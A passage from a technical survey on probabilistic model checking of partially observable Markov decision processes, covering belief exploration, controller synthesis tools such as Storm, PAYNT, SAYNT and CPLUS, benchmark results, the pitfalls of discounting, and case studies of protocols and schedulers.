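The other end of the interval comes from concrete policies. Any policy's probability of reaching the target is a lower bound on Pmax and an upper bound on Pmin. For example, a policy that reaches the hazard with probability 0.64 refutes the claim P≤0.6 [F hazard] and shows how an agent could violate it. If the target were a goal instead, and a designer needed a policy that reaches it with probability above 0.6, the designer could use this policy as it is.

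Such a bound is sound however the tool finds the policy, because the tool then computes the policy's value from the Markov chain that the policy and the POMDP form together. The tool can therefore guess, follow a heuristic or imitate an unreliable planner, although a bad search gives a loose bound.

### What memory buys in a nine-state model

The nine-state POMDP of Bork and colleagues from the previous section shows how much the answer depends on memory. The agent can take action a or b, and the query is the maximum probability of reaching a bad state. The initial state s₀ has the same observation as s₅ and s₆. An agent that sees the state can reach a bad state with certainty by taking b in s₅ and a in s₆, but an agent that sees only the observation cannot tell those two states apart.

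| Policy | Probability of reaching the bad state |
|---|---|
| Best policy without memory | 37/64, or about 0.58 |
| A policy that treats its first step differently | 23/36, or about 0.64 |
| Best policy with unlimited memory | At least 0.65, but below 0.7 |
| Best policy that sees the state | 1 |

The best memoryless policy always takes a. The policy in the second row takes b in its first step. After that, it takes a whenever it gets the observation shared by s₀, s₅ and s₆, and b otherwise. It needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the first step is over, and this is enough to refute the claim that the probability is at most 0.6, even though every memoryless policy satisfies that claim.

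### Exploring beliefs, then following a fixed policy

One way to find good policies is to explore part of the belief MDP. In their 2022 work on expected rewards, Bork and colleagues stop the exploration at some beliefs and assume that the agent follows a fixed observation-based policy σ from there on. The tool computes the value U(s) of σ from each state s once. The value of σ from a belief b is then

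Σ b(s) · U(s)

This resembles the cut-off for upper bounds, which uses the values under full observability. Here the sum is a lower bound on V(b) because the agent can follow σ.

The wait-or-commit example from the section on queries shows how exploring before the cut-off raises the lower bound on Pmax. Each wait moves the agent from the first state to the second with probability 1/2, and committing succeeds only from the second. Let σ wait or commit with probability 1/2 each at every step. From the second state, σ succeeds with probability 1. From the first, its value x satisfies x = ½ · (½x + ½ · 1), so x = 1/3. Without exploration, the lower bound is therefore 1/3. If the tool explores two waits before the cut-off, the belief is (1/4, 3/4) and the bound rises to 1/4 · 1/3 + 3/4 ≈ 0.833. With ten waits, it is about 0.999.

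Storm derives σ from the best actions under full observability. By default, it stops expanding beliefs when the number of beliefs exceeds the number of POMDP states times the largest number of states that share an observation. For the nine-state model, this limit is 9 · 3 = 27.

A poor choice of σ can make the bound useless. If the agent must avoid a hazard forever and σ eventually leads it into the hazard, every cut-off belief has a safety probability of 0. Chakraborty and colleagues observed this on grids where a robot must never fall into a hole. Storm explored between 3 and 18 million beliefs per grid, but its lower bound on the probability of staying safe was still 0.

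### Belief clipping

Beliefs can also approach a limit without reaching it, as in the two-door example with unlimited readings. The tool may then use its whole budget on beliefs that hardly differ. It cannot simply interpolate between neighbouring beliefs, because the value function is convex and interpolation would give an upper bound.

Belief clipping, also from the 2022 work, replaces a belief b with a nearby belief c and subtracts enough to keep the bound sound. It splits b into two parts:

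b(s) = (1 − Δ) · c(s) + δ(s), with every δ(s) ≥ 0

Here δ(s) is the probability clipped from state s, and Δ is the total. The smallest possible Δ is 1 minus the smallest ratio b(s)/c(s) among the states that c considers possible. The bound is

V(b) ≥ (1 − Δ) · V(c) + Σ δ(s) · L(s)

where L(s) is the minimum value from s under full sight. To see why this holds, suppose that an agent with belief b acts as if its belief were c. With probability 1 − Δ, its hidden state is distributed according to c, and the agent can do as well as V(c) allows. Otherwise, its state comes from the clipped part, and it gets at least L(s).

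For example, let b = (0.3, 0.7) and c = (0.25, 0.75). The ratios of b to c are 1.2 and 0.933, so Δ is 0.067, all of it clipped from the first state. If L is 0, the bound is 0.933 · V(c). The tool can continue exploring from c, and it can clip many other beliefs to c too.

Storm takes the candidates for c from a grid and finds the one with the smallest Δ by solving a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. It solves one program for each belief it clips, which can take a long time. On one network model, cut-offs alone took 2.3 seconds, while adding clipping with a grid resolution of 4 took 651 seconds and gave the same bound. Bork and colleagues conclude that clipping generally does not improve on cut-offs. On a grid model called Rocks, however, clipping lowered the upper bound on Rmin from 38 to the true minimum, 20.

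### Searching through whole families of controllers

The synthesis tool PAYNT searches through finite-state controllers instead of beliefs. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, describe how it handles many controllers at once. A family of controllers has a fixed set of nodes and, for each pair of a node and an observation, a list of permitted choices. Each choice consists of an action and a next node. To find the controller with the highest value, the search proceeds as follows:

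1. Build an MDP whose states are pairs of a POMDP state and a node. In this MDP, the agent's choice may depend on the hidden state.
2. Solve the MDP. Every controller in the family is also a policy of the MDP, so the maximum is an upper bound for the whole family.
3. If this bound is no higher than the value of the best controller found so far, discard the family.
4. If the MDP's best policy makes the same choice in all states with the same node and observation, it is a valid controller and the best in its family.
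5. Otherwise, find a node and an observation for which the policy makes conflicting choices, split the family by the choice made there, and search each part.

In a maze from the paper, the best policy under full observability goes right in one square and left in another that produces the same observation. PAYNT splits the memoryless controllers into those that go right on this observation, those that go left, and the rest. In the first two families, the MDP's policy can no longer treat the two squares differently, so the bounds tighten. PAYNT can also analyse a single controller that fails, identify the choices responsible, and discard every other controller that makes them.

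If small controllers are not good enough, PAYNT adds memory, and can limit it to selected observations. In the nine-state model, the agent chooses between two actions at three observations. With two nodes for each of these observations, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 controllers. If only the observation shared by s₀, s₅ and s₆ gets a second node, there are 4⁴ = 256, including the one that achieves 0.64.

Heck and colleagues use an SMT solver for the splitting, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. The solver fixes one choice at a time, and a model checker tests whether any way of completing the policy could still reach the threshold. In their example, a beetle on a grid must move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. Once the solver has chosen directions for three of the four colours, one check can show that no direction for the fourth will work, so the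 solver revises its earlier choices.

### Randomness in place of memory

PAYNT considers only deterministic controllers, but a randomized controller can sometimes work without memory. In the wait-or-commit example, a one-node deterministic controller either waits forever or commits immediately, and never succeeds. A one-node controller that commits with probability q at each step succeeds with probability (1 − q)/(1 + q), which is 0.98 for q = 0.01. A deterministic controller needs seven nodes to do as well, because it must count six waits before it commits.

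Junges and colleagues prove that finding a randomized controller is equivalent to parameter synthesis for Markov chains. The tool leaves the controller's probabilities as unknowns, such as q, and searches for values that make the resulting Markov chain satisfy the claim. With many nodes and observations, this becomes a non-convex optimization problem with thousands of variables, so a solver may return values far from the best. Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict PAYNT to deterministic controllers partly for this reason and partly because the behaviour of such controllers is easier to reproduce when debugging.

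In *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs*, Winterer, Wimmer and colleagues (2020) allow limited randomization. For each observation, their policy either picks one action or uses a probability distribution over actions that the user has fixed in advance. They report that the exact distribution often does not matter as long as the policy can randomize. If the policy still needs memory, they split a state into copies with different observations, so that the policy can tell apart situations that used to look the same. In one example, a space shuttle carries goods between two stations and sees a station only when facing it, so in empty space it has to remember which station comes next.

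### Combining the two searches

Belief exploration and controller search perform poorly on different models. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example for each method, in which the agent should reach a target in as few steps as possible.

In the first example, the best policy always takes the same action and needs 4 steps on average. PAYNT finds it in under a second. The belief MDP is infinite. After exploring 1,000 beliefs and using a random policy at the cut-offs, Storm finds a policy that needs about 4.1 steps on average.

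The second example has only nine beliefs, so Storm solves it easily. But the best controller needs three nodes, which gives PAYNT about 20 billion candidates. PAYNT finds the best one after 105 model-checking queries, then needs another 440 to prove that no other three-node controller is better.

The combined method, SAYNT, alternates between Storm and PAYNT and passes policies in both directions. Controllers from PAYNT replace the random policy at Storm's cut-offs, so in the first example Storm needs to explore only a few beliefs. Policies from Storm guide PAYNT's search. In the second example, PAYNT would normally start from the best policy under full observability, which begins with a pointless action. Storm's policy avoids this action and takes three different actions on the same observation, which shows that a controller needs at least three nodes to imitate it. With this guidance, PAYNT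 finds the best controller after 23 queries, and the total number of queries falls by a factor of ten.

SAYNT turns Storm's policy into a finite-state controller with one node for each explored belief and transitions that match the belief updates. At a cut-off, the controller switches to the fixed policy. The agent can therefore look up its next action without computing beliefs.

Neither tool alone solves Lanes+, a larger model from the same paper, within 15 minutes. Storm's policy needs 18,870 steps on average, and PAYNT's best controller, which has two nodes, needs 8,223. When Storm uses that controller at its cut-offs, it finds a policy that needs 6,471. When the tools keep exchanging policies, they reach the optimum of 4,805. The first three numbers are valid upper bounds on Rmin, but the best of them is about 35% above the optimum.

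### Learning a controller from a planner

Sampling planners handle much larger POMDPs than model checkers do. At each step, a planner such as DESPOT simulates possible futures from the agent's current situation and recommends an action, so there is no finished policy for a model checker to verify before deployment.

Chakraborty and colleagues extract a finite-state controller from such a planner. Their method, CPLUS, is based on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a finite automaton by asking questions about its behaviour. For a claim that the agent stays safe with probability above α, CPLUS works in a loop:

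1. Ask the planner which actions it would take after various observation histories, and record the answers in a table. Each row is a history, and each column is a possible continuation.
2. Build a controller that has one node for each distinct row. Histories after which the planner gave the same answers lead to the same node.
3. Have Storm compute the controller's probability of staying safe. If it is above α, return the controller.
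4. Otherwise, have Storm list unsafe paths with a total probability of at least 1 − α. Ask the planner what it would have done along these paths.
5. If the planner disagrees with the controller somewhere, add a column to the table that separates the histories involved, and return to step 1. If it never disagrees, report failure.

In the paper's example, a robot on a grid of four by three cells sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The robot should stay safe with probability above 0.7. The planner's first answer is to go right, so the first controller has one node and always goes right. Storm finds that this controller takes the robot off the grid after four successful moves, which happen with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. After further queries to the planner, CPLUS builds a controller with four nodes, which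 goes right three times and then moves up and down between two safe cells. The robot stays safe if the first three moves succeed, so it does so with probability at least 0.9³ = 0.729.

CPLUS may run forever or report failure even when a safe controller exists. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that it succeeds if the planner's answers follow a single policy that meets two conditions:

- A finite-state controller can represent the policy.
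- The policy exceeds the threshold by some margin ε when the planner scores it with a discount factor close enough to 1 for that margin.

Under these conditions, every failed check gives CPLUS a new correction. If the planner's policy matched the controller along all the unsafe paths, it would also follow those paths with probability at least 1 − α, and so it would not be safe enough either. The policy must therefore differ from the controller somewhere on those paths, and L* needs only finitely many such corrections to learn a finite controller. The user usually cannot check the conditions in advance, because a planner like DESPOT has no explicit policy to inspect.

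DESPOT's default discount factor is 0.95, so the planner may ignore a distant hazard, which can prevent CPLUS from finding a safe controller. CPLUS still cannot return an unsafe controller, because Storm checks the controller without discounting.

The experiments compared CPLUS with PAYNT and with Storm's belief exploration, under a time limit of 600 seconds. A second version of CPLUS used Storm's policy instead of DESPOT. In the hallway model, the robot must go right 50 times and then down. In the card games, the player draws random cards from a deck and must work out which card is missing or duplicated.

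| Model and threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm | PAYNT | Storm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | 53 nodes, 23 s | None found | 1.00 from 156 beliefs |
| 5 cards, one missing, 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | 47 nodes, 16 s | None found | 0.85 from 919 beliefs |
| 4 cards, one duplicated, 0.5 | 356 nodes, 225 s | 108 nodes, 184 s | None found | 0.56 from 2,526 beliefs |
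| 5 cards, one duplicated, 0.5 | None found | None found | None found | 0.51 from 19,603 beliefs |

CPLUS can therefore find controllers too large for PAYNT. But Storm alone met the threshold on all four models, in 93 seconds or less. On the grids with holes, where Storm failed, PAYNT usually found a safe one-node controller in about 0.01 seconds. CPLUS found none for the five largest of these grids at a threshold of 0.5. On every benchmark that CPLUS solved, at least one of the other tools also met the threshold.

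The clearer benefit of CPLUS is that its controllers are small. In a game with eight cards, one duplicated, and no fixed deadline, Storm explored 9.2 million beliefs, while CPLUS met a threshold of 0.2 with a 68-node controller. However, L* works poorly when there are many different observations, because each one adds new histories to the table. CPLUS also needs a time limit to handle reachability. In the hallway, for instance, the robot had to arrive within 100 steps.

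### When a limit on memory is safe

Limiting a controller to five nodes may reduce its performance, but the tool still computes the controller's exact value. If that value meets the requirement, the controller is sufficient, even if a larger one would do better. A small controller is also easier to inspect and can run on cheap hardware.

For an untrusted agent, the same limit leaves out policies that the agent could use. Suppose that a machine breaks down if it receives command A four times and then command B, and that any other sequence ends the run safely. The agent gets no feedback. A deterministic controller needs at least five nodes to cause the breakdown, one for each command, because returning to an earlier node would make it send A forever. A search through deterministic controllers would therefore return a maximum breakdown probability of 0 for one to four nodes and 1 for five. Getting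 the same maximum at several sizes doesn't rule out a higher one at the next size.

Allowing randomness would reveal some of the danger, since a one-node controller that sends A with probability 0.8 causes the breakdown in about 8% of runs. But 8% is only a lower bound on Pmax, which is 1.

Knowing how much memory the agent's hardware has rarely helps. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million controller nodes, but Chakraborty and colleagues note that PAYNT usually fails to finish when a solution needs more than a few nodes.

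Policy search is still useful against an untrusted agent because it can find counterexamples and show how much an upper bound could improve. In the nine-state model, no policy reaches the bad state with probability 0.7 or more, and some policy reaches it with probability 0.65, so a better proof could lower the bound by at most 0.05.

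## What the tools have computed on benchmarks and modelled systems

Researchers have run several tools on the same models to compare them. They have also used individual tools to answer questions about particular systems, such as how likely a dishonest party is to cheat in a protocol.

### Six methods on eleven models

Ho and colleagues tested their algorithm, HSVI-RP, against five other methods on eleven POMDPs. Every query was for the maximum probability of reaching a target. The runs used one core of a desktop processor, with 32 GB of memory and a two-hour limit. PRISM and HSVI-RP return both a lower and an upper bound. PAYNT, SAYNT and Storm's belief exploration return only lower bounds, which come from policies, and Storm's abstraction returns only an upper bound.

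The eleven models belong to six families:

- Nrp and Crypt are security protocols, described below with the other case studies.
- In Rocks, a planetary rover must collect a good rock and leave, but its long-range sensor sometimes misjudges the rocks.
- In Grid-av, a robot must reach a target square without hitting an obstacle, and it cannot see its position. The three versions have sides of 4, 10 and 20 squares. In the largest, half of all attempted moves leave the robot where it is.
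- In Drone, the agent must cross a 4-by-4 grid while avoiding a moving obstacle that it sees only within a radius of one or two squares.
- In Refuel, the agent cannot see its position, each move uses energy, and it can recharge only at certain stations.

| Model | States | PRISM | SAYNT (lower bound) | Storm (upper bound) | HSVI-RP | Time for HSVI-RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nrp8 | 125 | [0.125, 0.189] | 0.125 | 0.125 | [0.125, 0.125] | Under 1 s |
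| Crypt4 | 1,972 | [0.33, 0.77] | 0.33 | 0.33 | [0.33, 0.33] | 15.6 s |
| Rocks12 | 6,553 | No answer | 0.75 | 0.75 | [0.75, 0.75] | 2.8 s |
| Grid-av 4 | 17 | [0.21, 1.0] | 0.928 | 0.984 | [0.928, 0.928] | Under 1 s |
| Grid-av 10 | 101 | [0, 0.999] | 0.773 | 1.0 | [0.773, 0.774] | 8 s |
| Grid-av 20 | 401 | No answer | 0.667 | 1.0 | [0.782, 0.783] | 33 s |
| Drone 4-1 | 1,226 | No answer | 0.890 | 0.942 | [0.884, 0.957] | 7,200 s |
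| Drone 4-2 | 1,226 | No answer | 0.971 | 0.974 | [0.964, 0.976] | 7,200 s |
| Refuel6 | 208 | [0.67, 0.72] | 0.672 | 0.687 | [0.672, 0.672] | 1.4 s |
| Refuel8 | 470 | No answer | 0.445 | 0.509 | [0.445, 0.446] | 20 s |
| Refuel20 | 6,834 | No answer | 0.204 | 0.999 | [0.328, 0.999] | 1,356 s |

"No answer" means that PRISM ran out of time or memory. HSVI-RP's bounds come within 0.001 of each other on eight of the eleven models. Its clearest success is on Grid-av 20, where it proves in 33 seconds that every policy reaches the target with probability at most 0.8. The other methods together could not prove this, because they show only that Pmax lies between 0.667 and 1.

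HSVI-RP also needs far fewer beliefs than a breadth-first search. On Grid-av 4, Storm's exploration reached a lower bound of 0.928 after 118 seconds and 10 million beliefs. HSVI-RP reached the same lower bound, and a matching upper bound, with 194 beliefs.

The run times are weaker evidence than the bounds. HSVI-RP is written in Julia and several of its competitors in C++, and Ho and colleagues draw no firm conclusions about relative speed. For PRISM and Storm, they tried several settings and reported the best result, so the listed times exclude the time spent finding a good setting. They ran HSVI-RP with the same settings on all but the Drone models, where they added randomization to its search and averaged ten runs.

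### What the intervals settle

Storm and HSVI-RP each give an upper bound of 0.33 for Crypt4, which proves that every policy stays at or below 0.5. PRISM's interval of [0.33, 0.77] is too wide to prove this.

On Refuel20, the computed bounds place the maximum probability of reaching the target between 0.328 and 0.999, which leaves every threshold between those numbers undecided. The upper bound is close to what an agent with full observability would achieve, since Bork and colleagues computed 0.98 and 0.99 for such an agent on Refuel6 and Refuel8. The bounds found in two hours of search therefore give almost no information about how much the hidden position limits the agent.

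SAYNT found nearly optimal policies for Refuel6, Refuel8 and the two smaller grids within about six minutes, but it kept searching until the two-hour limit because it had no upper bound to confirm that they were nearly optimal. HSVI-RP could stop because its upper bound had come down to meet its lower bound.

Sound bounds from different tools can be combined if the tools analysed the same model. On Drone 4-2, SAYNT's best policy achieves 0.971 and Storm's upper bound is 0.974, which together give a tighter interval than HSVI-RP's. On Drone 4-1, however, the upper bound of 0.942 is one of four figures in the table that Ho and colleagues took from earlier papers. They list 3,026 state-action pairs for this model, but Bork and colleagues listed 2,954 in 2022, so the two groups may not have analysed the same model.

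Another borrowed figure understates Storm's performance. The table lists its upper bound on Grid-av 4 as 0.984, but Bork and colleagues had already lowered it to 0.94 in their 2020 experiments.

### Policies improve faster than proofs

In 2022, Bork and colleagues compared the lower bounds achieved by Storm's policies with upper bounds from its abstraction, and reported that they were mostly less than 10% off. On Refuel6, the policy achieved 0.67 against an upper bound of 0.69. On a network model with about 200,000 states, the policy earned an expected reward of 769 against an upper bound of 819. The gap was wider on Drone 4-1, where the policy achieved 0.79 and the upper bound was 0.94.

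Such a gap can come from a poor policy or a loose upper bound, and later results show that both occur. On Refuel8, the 2022 policy achieved 0.45 and the upper bound was 0.51. HSVI-RP has since placed Pmax between 0.445 and 0.446, so the policy was already optimal to two decimal places and the whole gap came from the upper bound. On Drone 4-1, SAYNT later found a policy that achieves 0.890, so much of that gap came from the earlier policy.

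### Why the number of states is a poor guide

In their 2020 experiments, Bork and colleagues limited Storm and PRISM to one hour and 32 GB per model. At the same grid resolution, Storm was often at least a hundred times faster. One network model took PRISM 503 seconds and Storm 2.17 seconds. Bork and colleagues attribute most of the difference to engineering and to the fact that Storm builds only the grid beliefs it reaches, although PRISM also computed both ends of the interval while Storm computed only one.

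The benchmark results suggest that the size of a POMDP does not indicate how hard it is to verify. Storm found the exact Rmax, 557, for a network model with about 20,000 states. A model of a robot with unreliable movement on a 4-by-4 grid has only 17 states, but the best bounds from two tools only placed the minimum expected number of steps to its target between 6.18 and 6.31.

For PRISM's uniform grid, the number of states that share an observation matters more than the total number of states. Norman and colleagues solved a scheduling model with 5,484 states in a few seconds because at most two of its states share an observation. A version of the cryptographers' protocol has fewer states, 4,741, but up to 36 of them share an observation. After more than 17 minutes, PRISM had only bounded Pmax between 0.25 and 1.

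The 2023 tool comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues shows where each tool reaches its limit. It included only three POMDP benchmarks and used a different one for each tool, so it does not rank them:

- PRISM ran out of time or memory on its benchmark at grid resolutions above 11.
- Storm ran out of memory on a Refuel grid with sides of length 10 at resolutions above 5. Its lower bound stopped improving after a certain number of beliefs.
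- PAYNT searched for controllers on a 4-by-4 Grid-av model. The first few memory nodes improved the result greatly and later ones helped much less. The search timed out for every controller with more than five nodes.

In their competition report, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe tool support for POMDPs and other advanced models as still in its infancy. The competition used 66 benchmarks for queries with several objectives. POMDPs are now a regular part of Storm, and the 2026 tutorial by Volk and colleagues introduces them to new users.

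### What discounting hides

Fast solvers for discounted POMDPs have existed for decades. Ho and colleagues tested whether the result from one of them, the widely used SARSOP, can be read as a probability when the discount factor is close to 1. They gave it 900 seconds per run and a reward of 1 for reaching the target.

| Discount factor | Grid-av 20 | Refuel8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | [0.028, 0.049] | [0.184, 0.184] |
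| 0.999 | [0.709, 0.721] | [0.438, 0.439] |
| 0.99999 | [0.781, 0.782] | [0.218, 0.987] |
| 1 − 10^−16 | [0, 1] | [0.00, 0.988] |
| No discounting (HSVI-RP) | [0.782, 0.783] | [0.445, 0.446] |

With a discount factor of 0.95, SARSOP's upper bound for Grid-av 20 is 0.049. This is a correct bound on the discounted value, but not on the maximum probability, which is about 0.78.

The size of the error depends on how long the agent takes. Suppose that the best policy reaches the target with probability p, and that each successful run takes n steps. With discount factor γ, this policy is worth

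γⁿ · p

If no other policy reaches the target sooner, this is the highest discounted value. For any γ below 1, it shrinks towards zero as n grows, however large p is. On Grid-av 20, a delay of 60 steps would explain SARSOP's result, because 0.95^60 · 0.78 is about 0.036, which lies inside the interval.

Discounting by a factor of 0.95 gives the same value as ending the run with probability 5% at each step, so that a run lasts 20 steps on average. If the target were a hazard, the solver would calculate the risk of early disasters and leave out most of the late ones. It would appear to prove that the probability of disaster is at most 0.05, when the agent could cause one with probability 0.78. For this reason, Bork and colleagues call discounting optimistic about future events and inadequate for some safety analyses.

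Discounting can also change which policy looks best. Suppose one route reaches a goal in 10 steps with probability 0.7, and another reaches it in 100 steps with probability 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first has a discounted value of about 0.42 and the second less than 0.006. The solver therefore chooses the short route, although it is less likely to succeed.

Raising the discount factor helps on some models but not others. With a factor of 0.99999, SARSOP converged in under a second on Grid-av 20 but left an interval from 0.218 to 0.987 on Refuel8. Ho and colleagues explain that beliefs in the Refuel models repeat in loops, so searching deeper yields little new information, and a trial may never end. The best factor for Refuel8 was 0.999, which is too low for Grid-av 20. Even with that factor, SARSOP's upper bound for Refuel8 was 0.439, below the 0.445 that an actual policy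 achieves.

### A device that should not leak a secret

Norman and colleagues used their extension of PRISM to analyse models of several systems. Some systems involve real time, so the team modelled these as timed automata, which are finite machines with clocks. They prove that, under certain conditions, advancing the clocks in whole units does not change the minimum or maximum reachability probability or expected reward. Each timed model then becomes an ordinary finite POMDP.

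The first system is the NRL pump, a device designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory. It passes messages from a low-security network to a high-security one and returns acknowledgements. A program on the high side could leak secrets through the timing of the acknowledgements, so the pump adds random delays to disguise that timing.

In the model, the high side holds a secret bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. It delays each acknowledgement by 2 time units if the bit is 0 and by a different amount, h₁, if the bit is 1. The agent is the low side, which cannot see the bit but observes how long each acknowledgement takes and then guesses the bit. The query is the maximum probability of guessing correctly.

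With h₁ = 16 and two messages, this probability is between 0.940 and 0.941. The POMDP has 243 states, and the analysis took four seconds at grid resolution 40. With 16 messages, the probability rises to 0.999. The random delays therefore do not protect the bit from two parties who use very different delays and have unlimited time. If the two delays are equal, the agent learns nothing, and its best chance is 0.5 however many messages it sends.

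A deadline limits the leak. With h₁ = 16 and eight messages, the probability of a correct guess is at most 0.501 within 50 time units and at most 0.532 within 100. The POMDP for the 100-unit deadline has 59,287 states and took almost five minutes to analyse.

In a fully observable model, the low side reads the bit directly and guesses correctly with probability 1, so the result is the same whether or not the pump leaks. When the bit is hidden, a designer can weigh the computed probabilities against the pump's speed, because the settings that leak more also slow the network down.

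### Protocols with a dishonest participant

In the non-repudiation protocol from the first section, the agent is the dishonest recipient, and the hidden value is the sender's secret number, drawn from 1 to K. Norman and colleagues compute the maximum probability that the recipient cheats successfully.

For K = 4, the POMDP has 39 states and the recipient's maximum probability of cheating successfully is exactly 0.25. Whenever PRISM's lower and upper bounds met, the answer was 1/K, so this recipient can do no better than guess the number. A designer can therefore make cheating as unlikely as required by increasing K. If the model let the recipient see the number, the recipient would succeed with probability 1 for every K, and the designer would wrongly conclude that K makes no difference.

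In a timed version, the recipient also has a decoder, and the maximum for K = 4 rises from 0.25 to 0.438 in a POMDP with 1,501 states. For K = 8, the model has 5,113 states, and PRISM could only place the maximum between 0.344 and 0.520, a range that is still far above 1/8.

The dining cryptographers protocol lets a group of cryptographers at a restaurant find out whether one of them or their employer paid the bill, without exposing a cryptographer who paid. Each cryptographer flips a coin and shows it to the neighbour on the right, then announces whether the two coins they can see agree. A cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. The number of "agree" announcements reveals whether the employer paid.

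In the POMDP model of the dining cryptographers protocol, the agent is one cryptographer trying to identify who paid. It sees two coins and all the announcements, and each of the other cryptographers is equally likely to have paid. For a group of three, PRISM finds that the minimum and maximum probabilities of identifying the payer are both exactly 0.5. The agent therefore learns nothing from the protocol about which of the other two paid, and no policy does better or worse than guessing. With full observability, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1. An earlier PRISM study modelled the protocol as an MDP, and the number of properties it had to check grew exponentially with the size of the group. With a POMDP, a single maximum-probability query is enough to check whether the agent can do better than a blind guess.

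### Schedulers that cannot see the machines

For a scheduler, a designer wants a good policy, and hiding information prevents the analysis from producing one that nobody could implement.

In the wireless network model, the scheduler sends packets to several users. Each user has a channel that switches at random between working and not working. The scheduler cannot see a channel's state, only whether packets arrive. Time is divided into periods, and the scheduler drops any packet not delivered by the end of its period.

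With two users and 20 periods, there are 40 packets. If each period has two time slots, the scheduler drops at least 19.3 packets on average, compared with 15.9 for one that could see the channels. Perfect knowledge of the channels could therefore save at most 3.4 packets, which a designer can use to decide how much effort to put into measuring them. With eight slots per period, the two averages fall to 3.2 and 2.56. The two POMDPs have 754 and 4,589 states, respectively.

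Norman and colleagues also used the bounds to test an earlier result, proved by hand, that a scheduler should sometimes send nothing even when packets are waiting. The explanation was that idling lets the scheduler learn about the channels. When packets have different priorities, the best total priority is between 36.322 and 36.324 if idling is allowed, and between 36.316 and 36.318 if it is not. The intervals do not overlap, so idling helps, but by no more than 0.008, or about 0.02%. When all packets have the same priority, idling does not help.

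In the task-scheduling model, two processors evaluate an arithmetic expression. The first is faster, but after each task it may enter a low-power state, and it then needs 4 picoseconds to wake up. The scheduler cannot see whether the processor is asleep. One version, a POMDP with 5,484 states, also makes the length of each task random:

| Probability of sleeping after a task | Minimum expected time (ps) | If the scheduler sees the power state (ps) |
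|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.21 | 15.96 |
| 0.5 | 18.73 | 18.23 |
| 0.75 | 21.29 | 20.53 |

Hiding the power state increases the time by less than 4% in each case. The fully observable model therefore gives a good estimate of the time, but its schedule would need information that the real scheduler lacks.

### Exact answers to the same questions

PRISM did not resolve several of these questions. For K = 8 in the simpler non-repudiation model, it used more than a million grid beliefs and returned the interval [0.13, 0.18]. For larger groups of cryptographers, its upper bound was 1.

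Bork and colleagues later found that every POMDP from this collection has only finitely many reachable beliefs, so a tool can skip the grid, build the complete belief MDP and solve it like any other MDP. For K = 8, this gives 1/8 in under a second. Ho and colleagues needed only 32 beliefs to get the same result.

The improvement is largest for six cryptographers. In the version that Bork and colleagues analysed, the POMDP has about 70,000 states but only about 20,000 reachable beliefs. Storm solved the belief MDP in 8.5 seconds and found a maximum probability of 0.2, the chance of a correct blind guess among five people. The minimum is also 0.2. Storm's grid abstraction gave an upper bound of 0.84 at best on the same model. It is therefore sensible to check whether the set of reachable beliefs is finite before trying any approximation.

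A finite belief MDP can still be too large to fit in memory. The network model with an Rmax of 557 has about 30 million reachable beliefs, and Storm took ten minutes to solve its full belief MDP. Storm ran out of memory on the version with three users and eight slots per period. Using grid methods on that version, Storm proved that the scheduler must drop at least 6.72 packets on average, and PRISM found a policy that drops 6.77.

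### Small models and familiar benchmarks

All of these systems are small. The largest model in the comparison by Ho and colleagues has 6,834 states. Volk and colleagues' model of the children's game Orchard has 22,500, more than three times as many. The case studies reach about 60,000 states, but only after their clocks are turned into whole-number counters. We can't tell from these results how wide the intervals would be for an agent that uses cameras, works with a large body of text or faces millions of possible situations.

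People also wrote every model by hand, choosing what the agent can see and do. These choices can matter a lot. For example, leaving out the recipient's decoder would hide the extra risk. Even tiny models can contain mistakes. Besides the error in the maze, Bork and colleagues report one in the original model of the cryptographers' protocol.

The comparisons are less independent than one might expect from the number of papers, because the papers share models. Bork and colleagues took their models from Norman and colleagues and added Drone, Refuel and Rocks. The 2022 study reused that collection, as did Ho and colleagues, who included some larger variants. Developers who know the benchmarks can choose heuristics that suit them, even without meaning to. One openly reported example is the extra randomization that HSVI-RP received for the Drone models.

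The ranking of the tools can change from one model to another. In the experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues, PAYNT did better than Storm on the grids with holes but worse on the hallway and the card games. Someone with a new model cannot tell from these tables which tool will give a useful interval, and would do best to run several and keep the tightest sound bound on each side.

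## From bounds over all policies to one trained agent

A buyer usually has one particular agent to judge and a limit on how likely a hazard may be. Every agent complies if Pmax is at or below the limit, and none can if Pmin is above it. When the limit lies between the two, only some agents comply, so the buyer has to check this agent's policy.

### One lake, three answers

Frozen Lake, a common test model, contains an example of each case. An agent starts in the top left corner of an icy grid (S) and should reach the bottom right corner (G) without falling into a hole (O):

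```
S . . .
. O . O
. . . O
O . . G
```

Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability of about 1/3, and in each of the two perpendicular directions with the same probability. A move off the grid leaves the agent where it is. The table sets a limit on three different events:

| Event | Pmin | Pmax | Limit | Who complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in within two moves | 0 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Every agent |
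| Never reaches the goal | 0.178 | 1 | 0.1 | No agent |
| Ever falls in | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Depends on the agent |

No hole borders the start, so the agent cannot fall in on its first move. It leaves the start with probability at most 2/3, and its second move then ends in the hole with probability at most 1/3, so Pmax over two moves is 2/9, or about 0.22. An agent can attain this by going down twice without observing anything, so Pmax does not depend on its sensors. The bound still holds if the agent is retrained, or even if it tries to fall in. But it weakens quickly, because Pmax over three moves is already 11/27, or about 0.41.

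Gross (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822, so every agent misses it with probability at least 0.178. This assumes that the agent sees its position. Hiding the position could raise this minimum but not lower it. If the highest acceptable probability of missing the goal is 0.1, training a better agent cannot meet that limit, and the environment has to change. For example, if the agent never slipped on the ice, it could walk around the holes and always reach the goal.

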